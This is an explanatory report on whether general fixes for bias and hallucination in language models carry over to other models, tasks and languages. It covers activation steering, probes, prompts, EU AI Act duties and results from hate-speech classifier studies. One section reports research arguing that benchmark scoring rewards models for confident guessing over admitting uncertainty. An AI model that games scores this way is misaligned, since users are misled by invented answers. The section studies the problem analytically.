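# Whether general fixes for bias and hallucination in language models transfer across models and tasks

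## What general mitigations are and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Usually one developer trains the model and other organisations build products on it, such as a tool that summarises medical notes, a bank's help desk, or a service that sorts job applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Many products rely on a few models, so a fault in one model can appear in all the products built on it, and developers would like a fix to spread the same way.

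A *general mitigation* is a change that developers make to reduce bias or hallucination in every use of a model, without knowing the particular application. *Application-specific tuning* adapts a model, or its instructions, sources or checks, to one use, with data or rules from that use. A mitigation *transfers* if it works in the setting where someone built or tested it and still works in another.

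### Bias and hallucination

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. One form of it in language models is a stereotyped association, such as when a model makes the man in its sentence a car salesman and the woman a nurse (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Another form is a gap between groups in errors or decisions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) describes hate speech classifiers that flag the harmless sentence "I am a Muslim". These classifiers have learned to link the word "Muslim" with hate speech, so they can wrongly flag people for mentioning their own religion.

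Gallegos and colleagues express gaps of this second sort as a formula. They compute a statistic M, such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms, for two groups, G and G′. The model is fair on that statistic if |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest tolerated gap. The choice of M, which they call subjective and contextual, matters a lot because a fix that equalises accuracy may leave the rate of false alarms unequal. A model can also pass the test for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole but fail it for Black women. Researchers speak of *intrinsic bias* when they measure a model's own associations and of *extrinsic bias* when they measure its decisions on a task, and the two measures can disagree.

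A *hallucination* is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should follow. A model can get a fact about the world wrong, as in an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) in which it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia instead of Riyadh. It can also contradict its source. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model writes in its summary that the company beat them.

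Liu and colleagues argue that one definition covers both cases, provided the evaluator specifies three things: what counts as true for the task, which part of that truth the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those terms. They ask what is being measured when a technique is reported to "reduce hallucinations by 40%", and whether the same gain can be expected elsewhere. They say the figure means little until the evaluator specifies what counted as true.

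*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only output that departs from the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is a hallucination under the wider definition above, but *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality instead. The choice of definition affects what a fix appears to achieve. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, reduces invention but adds no knowledge, whereas a current document can supply the right city. Some tasks call for invention or unequal treatment, so neither hallucination nor bias is always a fault.

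### Where a fix can go

Developers build a model in stages. They collect and clean text, then train on it for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the result of this pre-training a base model. A slightly wider sense is more useful for discussing transfer, so here *base model* means the shared model before anyone adapts it to a task, even if its developer has already trained it further for conversation. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections), usually on data for one task. A builder then assembles a system of instructions, documents and filters around the finished model.

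| Place | What changes | Usual scope | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts the model learns from | General in pre-training; specific when the texts come from one task | The developer; a deployer only for its own fine-tuning data |
| Post-training | The weights, after pre-training | General when the developer does it; specific when a deployer does | The developer; deployers with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
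| Standing instruction | The text that precedes every request | Either | Anyone who writes the system's instructions |
| Internal activations | The model's internal values while it runs | Usually general in aim, but fitted to one model | Whoever runs the model and can reach its internal values |
| Retrieval | The documents the model can draw on | Mostly specific, because someone chooses the collection; open web search is more general | The application's builder |
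| Output check | What reaches the user | Either: a toxicity filter is general, a check against a firm's price list is specific | The model's provider or the application's builder |

Which mitigations people can use depends largely on their access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it or edit its internal values. Customers can reach a closed model only through an interface, so they are limited to instructions, retrieval, output checks and whatever fine-tuning the provider sells.

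Whether a fix is general or specific does not depend on when it is applied. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) makes the more familiar distinction between prevention, which changes data or training, and mitigation, which repairs an output afterwards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes is practising prevention for one application, while a provider that applies one output filter to all its products is using a general mitigation.

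Mitigations that change the training data often rebalance it. In counterfactual data augmentation, which Yang and colleagues describe, developers add copies of existing sentences with words such as gendered pronouns swapped, then train on the enlarged set. Post-training can use example answers, or it can use rewards, where people rate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A standing instruction does not change the model's weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed equity framework, on models that screened job applicants.

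Karvonen and Marks also edited activations, and their procedure shows what such a fix consists of. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers, the activations. An *activation direction* is a line in the space of these values along which a concept such as gender or correctness appears to vary. To find one for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on two sets of texts that differed in the race of the person described, and averaged the activations of each set. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length one. Call this direction u. They then located the two averages on the line and took the midpoint, b. While the model runs, the edit moves every activation v to that midpoint along u and leaves the rest of it alone:

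v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. After the edit, a Black and a White applicant have the same value on the coordinate that used to distinguish them. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, but it badly damaged some models in preliminary trials. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, could no longer give valid answers.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether the model's answer is correct. It does not change the model by itself, but a system can use its score to withhold an answer or send it to a person. In three open models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects a property was not the best one for changing it. They steered each model by adding a direction to its activations, and compared directions at an equal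 side effect on unrelated text. Steering with the direction from the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

*Retrieval* means fetching documents and giving them to the model to base its answer on. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, retrieval changes the information available to the model, training changes what the model has learned about the world, and an external checker changes how someone judges the model's claims. Two fixes that both "reduce hallucination" may therefore address different problems.

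### Another model, task, domain, group or language

A fix developed in one setting may be applied to a different model, task, subject domain, social group or language. A developer may also fine-tune the fixed model, which could undo the fix. If a fix still works after one of these changes, that is weak evidence that it will work after the others. For example, an instruction that stops a model favouring men in hiring may do nothing about nationality bias in hiring or gender bias in loan decisions.

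Jin and colleagues designed their experiments to separate several of these changes. They fine-tuned a language model on one dataset with a bias-reducing method, removed the final layer, which assigns the labels, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset with no further measures against bias. In the easiest setting, the two datasets were halves of one collection, so only the later fine-tuning could weaken the fix. They then changed the domain or the task, for instance by moving between two hate speech collections with different sources and labelling rules. In the hardest setting, they combined several fixes in a single model, such as one for dialect bias and one for gender bias.

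Settings can differ by a little or a lot. For languages, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a steering direction works less well in a second language the more the model's representations of the two languages differ. A claim that a fix "works across languages" should therefore at least specify which languages.

### The recipe and the fitted object

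"Transfer" can also mean two different things, and confusing them causes many misunderstandings in this field. In *method transfer*, the same method works when someone refits it in the new setting. In *artefact transfer*, the fitted object itself (a prompt, a probe, a direction, or an adapter of extra weights) works there unchanged.

The activation edit by Karvonen and Marks involves both method transfer and artefact transfer. They computed the race and gender directions afresh in each model they edited instead of reusing, for example, Gemma's race direction in Mistral's model. This is method transfer across models. Within each model, they took directions from short synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés, which is artefact transfer across data.

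A direction can't be copied directly from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker explain that the two models' activations lie in spaces with different dimensions and axes, so the numbers that make up a direction in one model have no meaning in the other. They therefore ran pairs of models on the same neutral sentences, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and used the map to transfer directions. Across truthfulness and sentiment in three models, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, and transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. Sadeghi and Becker treat the advantage of probes as a tendency, since nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used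 a similar map between two sizes of one model to steer the language of the reply. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between.

A prompt needs no map, since anyone can paste it into another model. Whether it helps is another question, and automatically optimised prompts offer some evidence, though on tasks other than bias:

- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimised for one model and given to another changed accuracy on a language inference test by −1.4% on average.
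- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports a kinder result on chess puzzles: of 49 pairings of models, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed level.
- In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts found on two other models gave a small Qwen model 64–67% of the gain in variety that prompts found on Qwen itself gave.

Optimised prompts are tuned to the failings of a particular model, so a plain request to ignore race could well work better on other models. But the ease of copying a prompt to another model isn't evidence that it will work there.

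For a small firm, artefact transfer and method transfer differ mainly in how much work remains. Jin and colleagues note that a direct fix can require extra training objectives, a measure of fairness suited to the task, labels for attributes such as dialect, and demographic data about users. Artefact transfer would spare the firm most of this work, while method transfer would leave the firm to do all of it, though with a method already shown to work.

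### Retained share

Studies report bias in different units, which makes it hard to compare how much of a fix survives a move. One ratio helps:

retained share = (bias without a fix − bias with the transferred fix) / (bias without a fix − bias with a direct fix)

A *direct fix* is one made in the target task itself. In an invented example, a hiring tool invites one group to interview 10 percentage points more often than another. A transferred fix reduces the gap to 4 points, and a direct fix reduces it to 2. The transferred fix therefore removes 6 points and the direct fix removes 8, so the retained share is 6/8, or 75%. A share of zero means that the transferred fix had no effect, and a negative share means that it made the bias worse. A share above 100% means that the transferred fix worked better than the direct one, which is possible, although Jin and colleagues expect the direct fix to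 be the most effective in most cases.

Retained share is a measure coined here for comparison, not an established one in the field. It is similar to the ratios that Sadeghi and Becker compute for probes and steering directions. It is undefined when the direct fix does nothing, because the denominator is then zero, and unstable when the direct fix does very little. For example, if a direct fix reduces the gap from 10 points to 9.5 and a transferred one reduces it to 9, the retained share is 200% even though the tool is still about as biased as before.

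The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully, because a model that has gone through an extra round of training may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the fix. Jin and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons without bias mitigation, one with the extra round of training and one without it. The choice of scale can also make a result look better than it is. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target's performance on a measure with a ceiling, which the target's own probes had nearly reached. The same transferred probes kept 65–79% on a scale without that ceiling.

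## Three views: fix the shared model, fix each application, or do both

Researchers disagree about where developers should focus their efforts to reduce bias and hallucination. Some would fix the shared model so that every product built on it starts out better. Others would leave most of the work to the people who build each application, because they have the data for the task and can see who might be harmed. Model developers and application builders could also divide the work.

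Much of the dispute about bias concerns the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the claim that biases a model learns in pre-training reappear in its behaviour after it is adapted to a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis this name in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. If it is true, repairing the base model could reduce bias in every application built on it, but if not, the applications may stay as biased as they were.

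### Fix the shared model

In 2020, most methods for reducing bias worked on one classifier at a time, so a team that moved to a new dataset had to start again. Jin and colleagues argued that this took more work and data than much of the growing community that fine-tunes language models could manage. They proposed that someone with the necessary data reduce the bias in a model once and then share the model. They called this approach "more efficient and accessible" than reducing bias directly in each classifier, though it is less effective.

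A weaker fix in a shared model can remove more bias in total than stronger fixes in a few applications, because it reaches every application. Suppose 100 firms build hiring tools on one model, and each tool invites one group to interview 10 percentage points more often than another. Only ten of the firms have the staff and data for a direct fix, which reduces the gap by 8 points. If only those ten firms act, the average gap across the 100 tools falls to 9.2 points. A fix in the shared model with a retained share of 50% reduces each gap by only 4 points, but it does so in all 100 tools, so the average falls to 6 points. When the tools have equal numbers of applicants, the shared fix removes more bias in total whenever its retained share exceeds the proportion of firms that would otherwise make a direct fix. If the ten firms handle most of the applicants, their direct fixes can remove more.

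Jin and colleagues were writing about builders who fine-tune, but many builders now do not or cannot. *Bias after Prompting*, a 2025 Apple study by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, lists the obstacles as too little computing power, no data for the task, no expertise in machine learning, and no access to the weights. These builders adapt a model by writing a prompt, and none of the anti-bias prompts that Sivakumar and colleagues tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. If builders can change only the prompt and prompts are unreliable, that leaves the model's developer to reduce the bias. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore want the field to shift its primary focus to bias in pre-trained models. They also warn that readers could take from earlier work the "dangerous assumption" that bias does not carry over into adapted models. A developer who believed this could treat the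 fairness of the base model as unimportant.

Sivakumar and colleagues' recommendation goes somewhat further than their evidence. They found that a model's biases before and after prompting were correlated, but they explicitly make no claim about cause. Builders can use such a correlation to judge where to expect bias. Testing whether a repair at the source would remove that bias requires making the repair and measuring the application again, which they did only in a small exploratory trial of internal edits.

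General mitigations can also help in uses that nobody planned. When a manager pastes three CVs into a general chatbot and asks whom to interview, no application builder has chosen a fairness measure, collected task data or written a check, so any protection the applicants have must already be in the chatbot. This is perhaps the best practical argument for general mitigations, since it holds even if they work much less well than direct ones.

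For hallucination, the case rests on incentives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with pre-training. They prove that a model that fits its training text well will still produce certain errors, even if every sentence in that text is true. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so if it has not seen the date, it can only guess or answer "I don't know".

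Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers instead tune their models to do well on popular tests, which reward guessing. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

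Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination benchmark would change little. They compare the problem with a model's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests, but a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of them. They therefore want the people who run the main benchmarks to change their scoring so that it no longer penalises honest uncertainty.

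Application builders cannot make that change. Retrieval does not remove the need for it, because the usual scoring in training still rewards a model for guessing when a search fails to settle a question. Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and the review of benchmarks. They did not train a model under the revised scoring, so how far the benefit would spread across domains still has to be tested.

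### Fix each application

The opposing view, that developers should fix each application, starts from the harm a model can do in use. Steed and colleagues studied two classifiers built on the same base model, RoBERTa. One predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. If it recognises surgeons less often when their biographies use "she", female surgeons may get fewer calls from recruiters who rely on it. The other flags toxic comments. Like the hate speech classifiers that react to "Muslim", it may flag a harmless post because it contains the word "queer". The first harm comes from failing to give a correct label, and the second from a false alarm. A developer who repairs RoBERTa without knowing about either use cannot decide which error matters.

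Steed and colleagues also argue that the task data shape the result more than the base model does. Because fine-tuning comes last, a classifier can learn to connect surgery with men from the biographies in its task data, even if the developer had already removed that connection from the base model. In their two tasks, bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the final disparities than bias in the base model did, and they describe interventions on the base model as "mostly futile in the cases we study". They advise builders to concentrate on data quality and on the harms specific to their setting.

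Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, reached much the same position in work on BERT, an early language model from Google. They work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, though they don't write on its behalf. Such teams examine a bank's models before and during use, so the advice comes from people close to the application.

Baksi and colleagues also partly answer the complaint that builders lack demographic labels. They gave every word a "femaleness" score, based on its position along a gender direction in a space of word meanings, and averaged the scores over each biography. Sorting the biographies by whether the average was above or below zero would have matched the recorded gender 96% of the time. A builder could therefore test for gender bias without asking anyone's gender. But English biographies contain many words that reveal gender,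 and the method needs text that describes the person. They did not show that it works for religion, age or dialect.

Neither group found it easy to fix an application. In both studies, balancing the numbers of men and women in the task data did little to reduce bias, and Baksi and colleagues made progress only when they removed a wider set of words that hinted at gender. In their titles, Steed and colleagues say that work on the base model is insufficient, while Baksi and colleagues say that work on the application is enough. The second claim is much stronger, and two classification tasks are a narrow basis for it. Both groups warn that their results may not extend beyond classification.

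Their argument also has to be adapted for current products. Many builders give a large model instructions and documents but never fine-tune it, so there may be no task dataset to clean. The equivalent advice would be to take care with the instructions, the worked examples in the prompt and the documents the model retrieves.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, raise a different problem, which is measurement. A developer who repairs a shared model has to test the repair, and the usual bias tests are short puzzles. In one, the model must say who "he" is in the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and then do the same with "she". Another well-known benchmark includes questions where the model must guess, from almost no information, whether a girl or a boy is better at maths. Lum and colleagues call these "trick tests"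 and doubt that many people outside research would ever ask such things.

They compared puzzles of this kind with three tasks that people do give to language models:

- writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job;
- inventing a profile of a typical user for a product team;
- writing a simple paragraph for someone learning English.

Each task covered the same 40 occupations. Lum and colleagues measured how closely the characters' genders followed stereotypes, how far they were from an even split, and whether they leaned towards men overall. They used the same three measures for the puzzles, so different formulas could not explain a mismatch between the results of the two kinds of test.

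Among three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the middle one was the least biased on every puzzle. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, fewer than the three or so expected from picking a size at random. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to design a better general test. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still invent stereotyped user profiles. Lum and colleagues conclude that each context needs its own evaluation.

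The study is small, covering seven models from two old families, one kind of bias, and prompts the researchers wrote themselves. It also answers a narrower question than whether general fixes work, because Lum and colleagues compared different models instead of repairing one and measuring the effect in its applications. A repair could succeed in practice even if results on the puzzles didn't improve. The developer would then have to check each realistic use separately, which brings back some of the work a general fix is supposed to save.

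### Do both

Most of these researchers favor one approach but concede some need for the other. Jin and colleagues recommend repairing the shared model, but add that "proper evaluation of bias may still be required" in the application, especially where someone needs a guarantee. Steed and colleagues put the application first but do not excuse the developers of base models, because they regard a model's stereotypes as harmful even before anyone builds a product on it.

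The two groups' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues reduced bias through an extra round of fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues see that result as consistent with their own, because it shows that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. The interventions that Steed and colleagues found futile were different, such as editing a model's internal representation of words before fine-tuning. "Fix the shared model" therefore covers methods that differ widely in how likely they are to work, and evidence against one is not equally strong evidence against the others.

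Kalai and colleagues come closest to an explicit plan for dividing the work. They accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the problem, the application and its users. Guessing is more acceptable in a quiz game, for example, than at a pharmacy's help desk. Because developers of general models would struggle to agree on one penalty, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. Developers would train the model to obey any such threshold, and application builders would choose the number.

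For the plan to work, the model's confidence has to be reliable in the builder's field. Suppose a pharmacy sets the threshold at 90%. If the model's confidence is accurate for general knowledge but too high for drug doses, the model will answer dosing questions it should decline, and the pharmacy will discover this only by testing it on drug doses. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow thresholds in this way.

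The work of reducing bias can be divided similarly. The developer reduces stereotyped associations in general, and the builder decides which statistic to compare between groups, how large a gap to tolerate, and how to test for it. Someone who screens job applicants may care most about the rate of interview invitations, while a website that moderates comments may care about how often acceptable comments are flagged.

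Doing both takes more work, and the two benefits do not always add up. An application might produce 100 false claims a week, of which a check designed for that application catches 70 and misses 30. If the developer then improves the shared model so that only 40 false claims reach the check, and the check still catches 70% of them, 12 get through. But the improvement may have removed mainly the easy errors, which the check would have caught anyway. If the check catches only 12 of the remaining 40, 28 get through, almost as many as with the check alone. Adding a general fix to a specific one is therefore most useful when the two address different errors.

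Application-level fixes also need maintenance. When a developer updates the shared model, a builder's thresholds and probes may no longer suit it, so the builder has to test them again. A general fix can even do harm if it leads builders to believe they no longer need to test.

### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both sides. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. A system here is a finished application, such as a tool for sorting CVs.

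The chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers to document each model and to give the firms that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also manage "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with those capabilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the accompanying code that requires a provider to decide who within the company oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. These duties do not set a permitted level of bias for hiring or lending.

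Uses of that sort come under the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Providers of such systems have duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a recent amendment left these duties unchanged. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

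Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have separate obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, says deployers' checks also start on 2 December 2027. He describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. The method does not average across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot cancel out a high risk of discrimination.

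A deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies the system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A small firm that turns a general assistant into a CV sorter could become responsible for managing the risk of bias without access to the weights or the original training data. Jin and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues had this kind of firm in mind. Such a firm has a strong legal reason to want a good shared model, but using one does not by itself fulfil its duties.

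Builders also have little detailed guidance so far. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets the relevant European standards, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026. That standard covers quality management in the firms that provide these systems.

### Questions on which the views part

The three views disagree on seven questions, and experiments provide evidence on all of them. A result rarely supports one view completely. Doing both usually looks best when a general fix helps but leaves problems that work on each application can solve.

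| Question | Result that favours fixing the shared model | Result that favours fixing each application | Result that favours doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does bias removed from a base model stay removed after fine-tuning or prompting? | The retained share is high after ordinary adaptation | Bias returns, or follows the task's own data | Part of the reduction survives, and a direct fix adds to it |
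| Do anti-bias instructions and internal edits hold in realistic decisions? | The same fix works on short test questions and on real CVs | The fix fails once the prompt contains realistic detail | The fix narrows most gaps, but some decisions need further work |
| Does reducing one bias carry over to other groups, languages and models? | Other biases shrink too | Other biases stay the same or grow | One recipe works widely, after refitting with local data |
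| Does one internal signal of error work across tasks and models? | A probe fitted on one task detects errors in new tasks | A probe works only on the task that supplied its data | A shared probe works once each builder resets its threshold |
| Does training a model to be accurate or to abstain work in every domain? | False answers fall in unfamiliar fields, and few correct answers disappear | The gains stay in the fields used for training, or the model declines too often | The model reliably follows the threshold that each application sets |
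| What do retrieval and application-specific tuning add, and what do they cost? | They add little to a good shared model, or damage its other abilities | They remove errors that general fixes miss, at a price small builders can pay | They add most when the shared model is already good |
| Is the same output a fault in every task? | Nearly all tasks agree on what counts as a fault | An output that is wrong in one task is often right in another | Tasks share a core of faults but need their own exceptions |

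## Whether bias removed from a base model stays removed after fine-tuning or prompting

Researchers have tested the bias transfer hypothesis in two ways. Some measure bias in a base model and in an application built on it, then check whether the two measurements are correlated. Others alter the base model, adapt it, and check whether bias in the application changes. The second method tests a fix more directly, but the first is older and still influences the debate.

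### Whether intrinsic bias predicts bias in an application

Around 2020, about a third of research papers on bias in language technology dealt with word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers and words with similar uses have similar lists. Researchers usually measured their bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, such as career words A and family words B, the test computes

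s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

where cos, the cosine similarity, is high when the lists for two words point in similar directions. The WEAT score is the sum of s over a set of male words minus its sum over a set of female words, divided by a standard deviation. A score of zero means that the male and female words lean equally towards careers.

A developer who lowers this score hopes that a product built on the embeddings will treat men and women more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no research that had confirmed this, so they tested it. They trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, then both lowered and raised the bias, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper"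 further apart or closer together in the finished embeddings. After each change they measured WEAT, trained a complete system on the embeddings, and compared its errors between groups. Some systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and others resolved English pronouns, such as working out whether "she" in a sentence means the nurse or the farmer.

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared WEAT, a measure of bias in word embeddings, with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models, and found no correlation that held in all conditions. In pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderately positive when the system used word2vec embeddings, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and the gap between groups in how much hate speech the system caught was positive when the finished embeddings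 were edited and negative when the training text was edited. Even without debiasing, the classifier's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. A developer who relied on WEAT could therefore report less bias while bias in the application stayed the same or got worse.

Part of the mismatch comes from WEAT's word lists, which may have little to do with the words that matter in the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with word lists taken from the task's own bias test. The correlations became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun systems had a gap of around 0.1 in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1.

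*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the opposite change. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they computed the intrinsic measure on a different dataset. A weak correlation can mean that bias does not carry over, or only that the two tests measured different things. To tell which, researchers have to change the model and measure the effect.

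### Repairing the model by training it on a related task

Jin and colleagues did this with RoBERTa. In the first stage of the procedure above, they tried two ways to reduce bias in the encoder, the part of the network they kept for the second stage.

*Explanation regularisation* discourages a model from relying on particular words. For hate speech, these are 25 names of social groups, such as "Muslim". The importance φ(w, x) of a word w in a sentence x is the change in the model's prediction when someone deletes the word. Training minimises

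L + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where L is the ordinary classification loss, the sum covers the listed words that occur in x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still flag a sentence that mentions Muslims, but the rest of the sentence has to justify it.

*Adversarial debiasing* is meant to hide an attribute, such as the writer's dialect, from the classifier. It trains a second, small classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. At the same time, it trains the encoder to do its own task well and to make the adversary fail. If this works, the encoder's output contains little information about dialect that the adversary can use.

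Neither method worked for every type of bias. Explanation regularisation did not work for gender bias, and adversarial debiasing produced useless classifiers when Jin and colleagues applied it to bias involving group names.

Their clearest test of transfer uses two hate speech collections, the Gab Hate Corpus (GHC), from the social network Gab, and Stormfront, from a white supremacist forum. They measured bias on 77,000 sentences built from templates. For each of the 25 groups, they took the difference between the false alarm rate on sentences naming that group and the overall false alarm rate, then added up the absolute differences. The table shows this summed gap and two versions of the retained share, computed from their figures.

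| Move | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extra training, no fix | Transferred fix | Direct fix | Retained share against ordinary fine-tuning | Retained share against extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half of GHC to the other | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 | 69% | 60% |
| GHC to Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 | 60% | 31% |
| Stormfront to GHC | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 | 49% | 18% |

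From GHC to Stormfront, the transferred fix reduced the gap from 11.51 to 6.86, and the direct fix reduced it to 3.80. The transferred fix therefore achieved about 60% of the direct fix's reduction, or (11.51 − 6.86) / (11.51 − 3.80). But the results varied a lot between runs. The starting gap of 11.51 has a margin of ±5.1, and changing only that number to the top or bottom of its range changes the 60% to 76% or to below zero.

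The choice of baseline matters just as much. A model first trained on GHC without bias mitigation already had a gap of only 8.26 on Stormfront, so 3.25 of the 4.65 points of improvement came with the extra training and only 1.40 with the mitigation. Against this stricter baseline, the retained share falls to 31%. It is 60% when the two datasets are halves of one collection and 18% when the model moves from Stormfront to GHC, so much of the benefit seems to disappear when the data change. Jin and colleagues' overall claim that the effects transfer is correct for these data, but the part they can credit to mitigation is fairly small.

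Other tests of the same Stormfront classifiers gave very different results. On 25,000 harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention the groups, the false alarm rate was 27% with ordinary fine-tuning, 19% with the transferred fix and 16% with the direct one, for a retained share of 76%. On Stormfront's own posts, the transferred fix reduced the gap only from 18.09 to 18.03, while the direct fix reduced it to 13.43, for a retained share of about 1%. Jin and colleagues trust this result less because it depends on far fewer examples, but those posts are also the most similar to what a Stormfront classifier would process in use.

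In one case, a transferred fix worked better than the direct ones. Classifiers of toxic posts often flag harmless tweets in African American English, so Jin and colleagues applied bias fixes to a model on one Twitter dataset and then fine-tuned it on another. They tested it on a large collection of tweets in that dialect, all of which they treated as harmless. The ordinary classifier labeled 78.8% of them harmless, compared with 76.6% and 77.5% for the two direct fixes and 81.2% for the best transferred fix. Because the direct fixes removed no bias, it would be meaningless to calculate what share of their effect the transferred fix retained. A much cruder method, which set the model's stored values for common dialect words to zero before the second round of training, reached 81.0%.

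In pronoun resolution, however, a model repaired for gender bias ended up more biased than one given no extra training. Jin and colleagues repaired the model while training it to predict occupations from biographies, then fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 8.04 points without the biography training, 10.54 with it, and 9.27 with both the biography training and the repair. The repair therefore removed about half of the bias that the biography training had added.

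Ideally, a shared model would be repaired for many biases at once, but this proved harder than repairing one. When Jin and colleagues repaired one model for both group names and dialect, using GHC and a Twitter dataset, the gap on Stormfront was 8.40, compared with 6.86 after the single repair. When they used Stormfront in place of GHC, one such combination left a gap of 21.25 on GHC, slightly more than the 20.01 with no repair. When they added gender as a third target, one combination of methods produced a usable pronoun resolver in only one of six runs.

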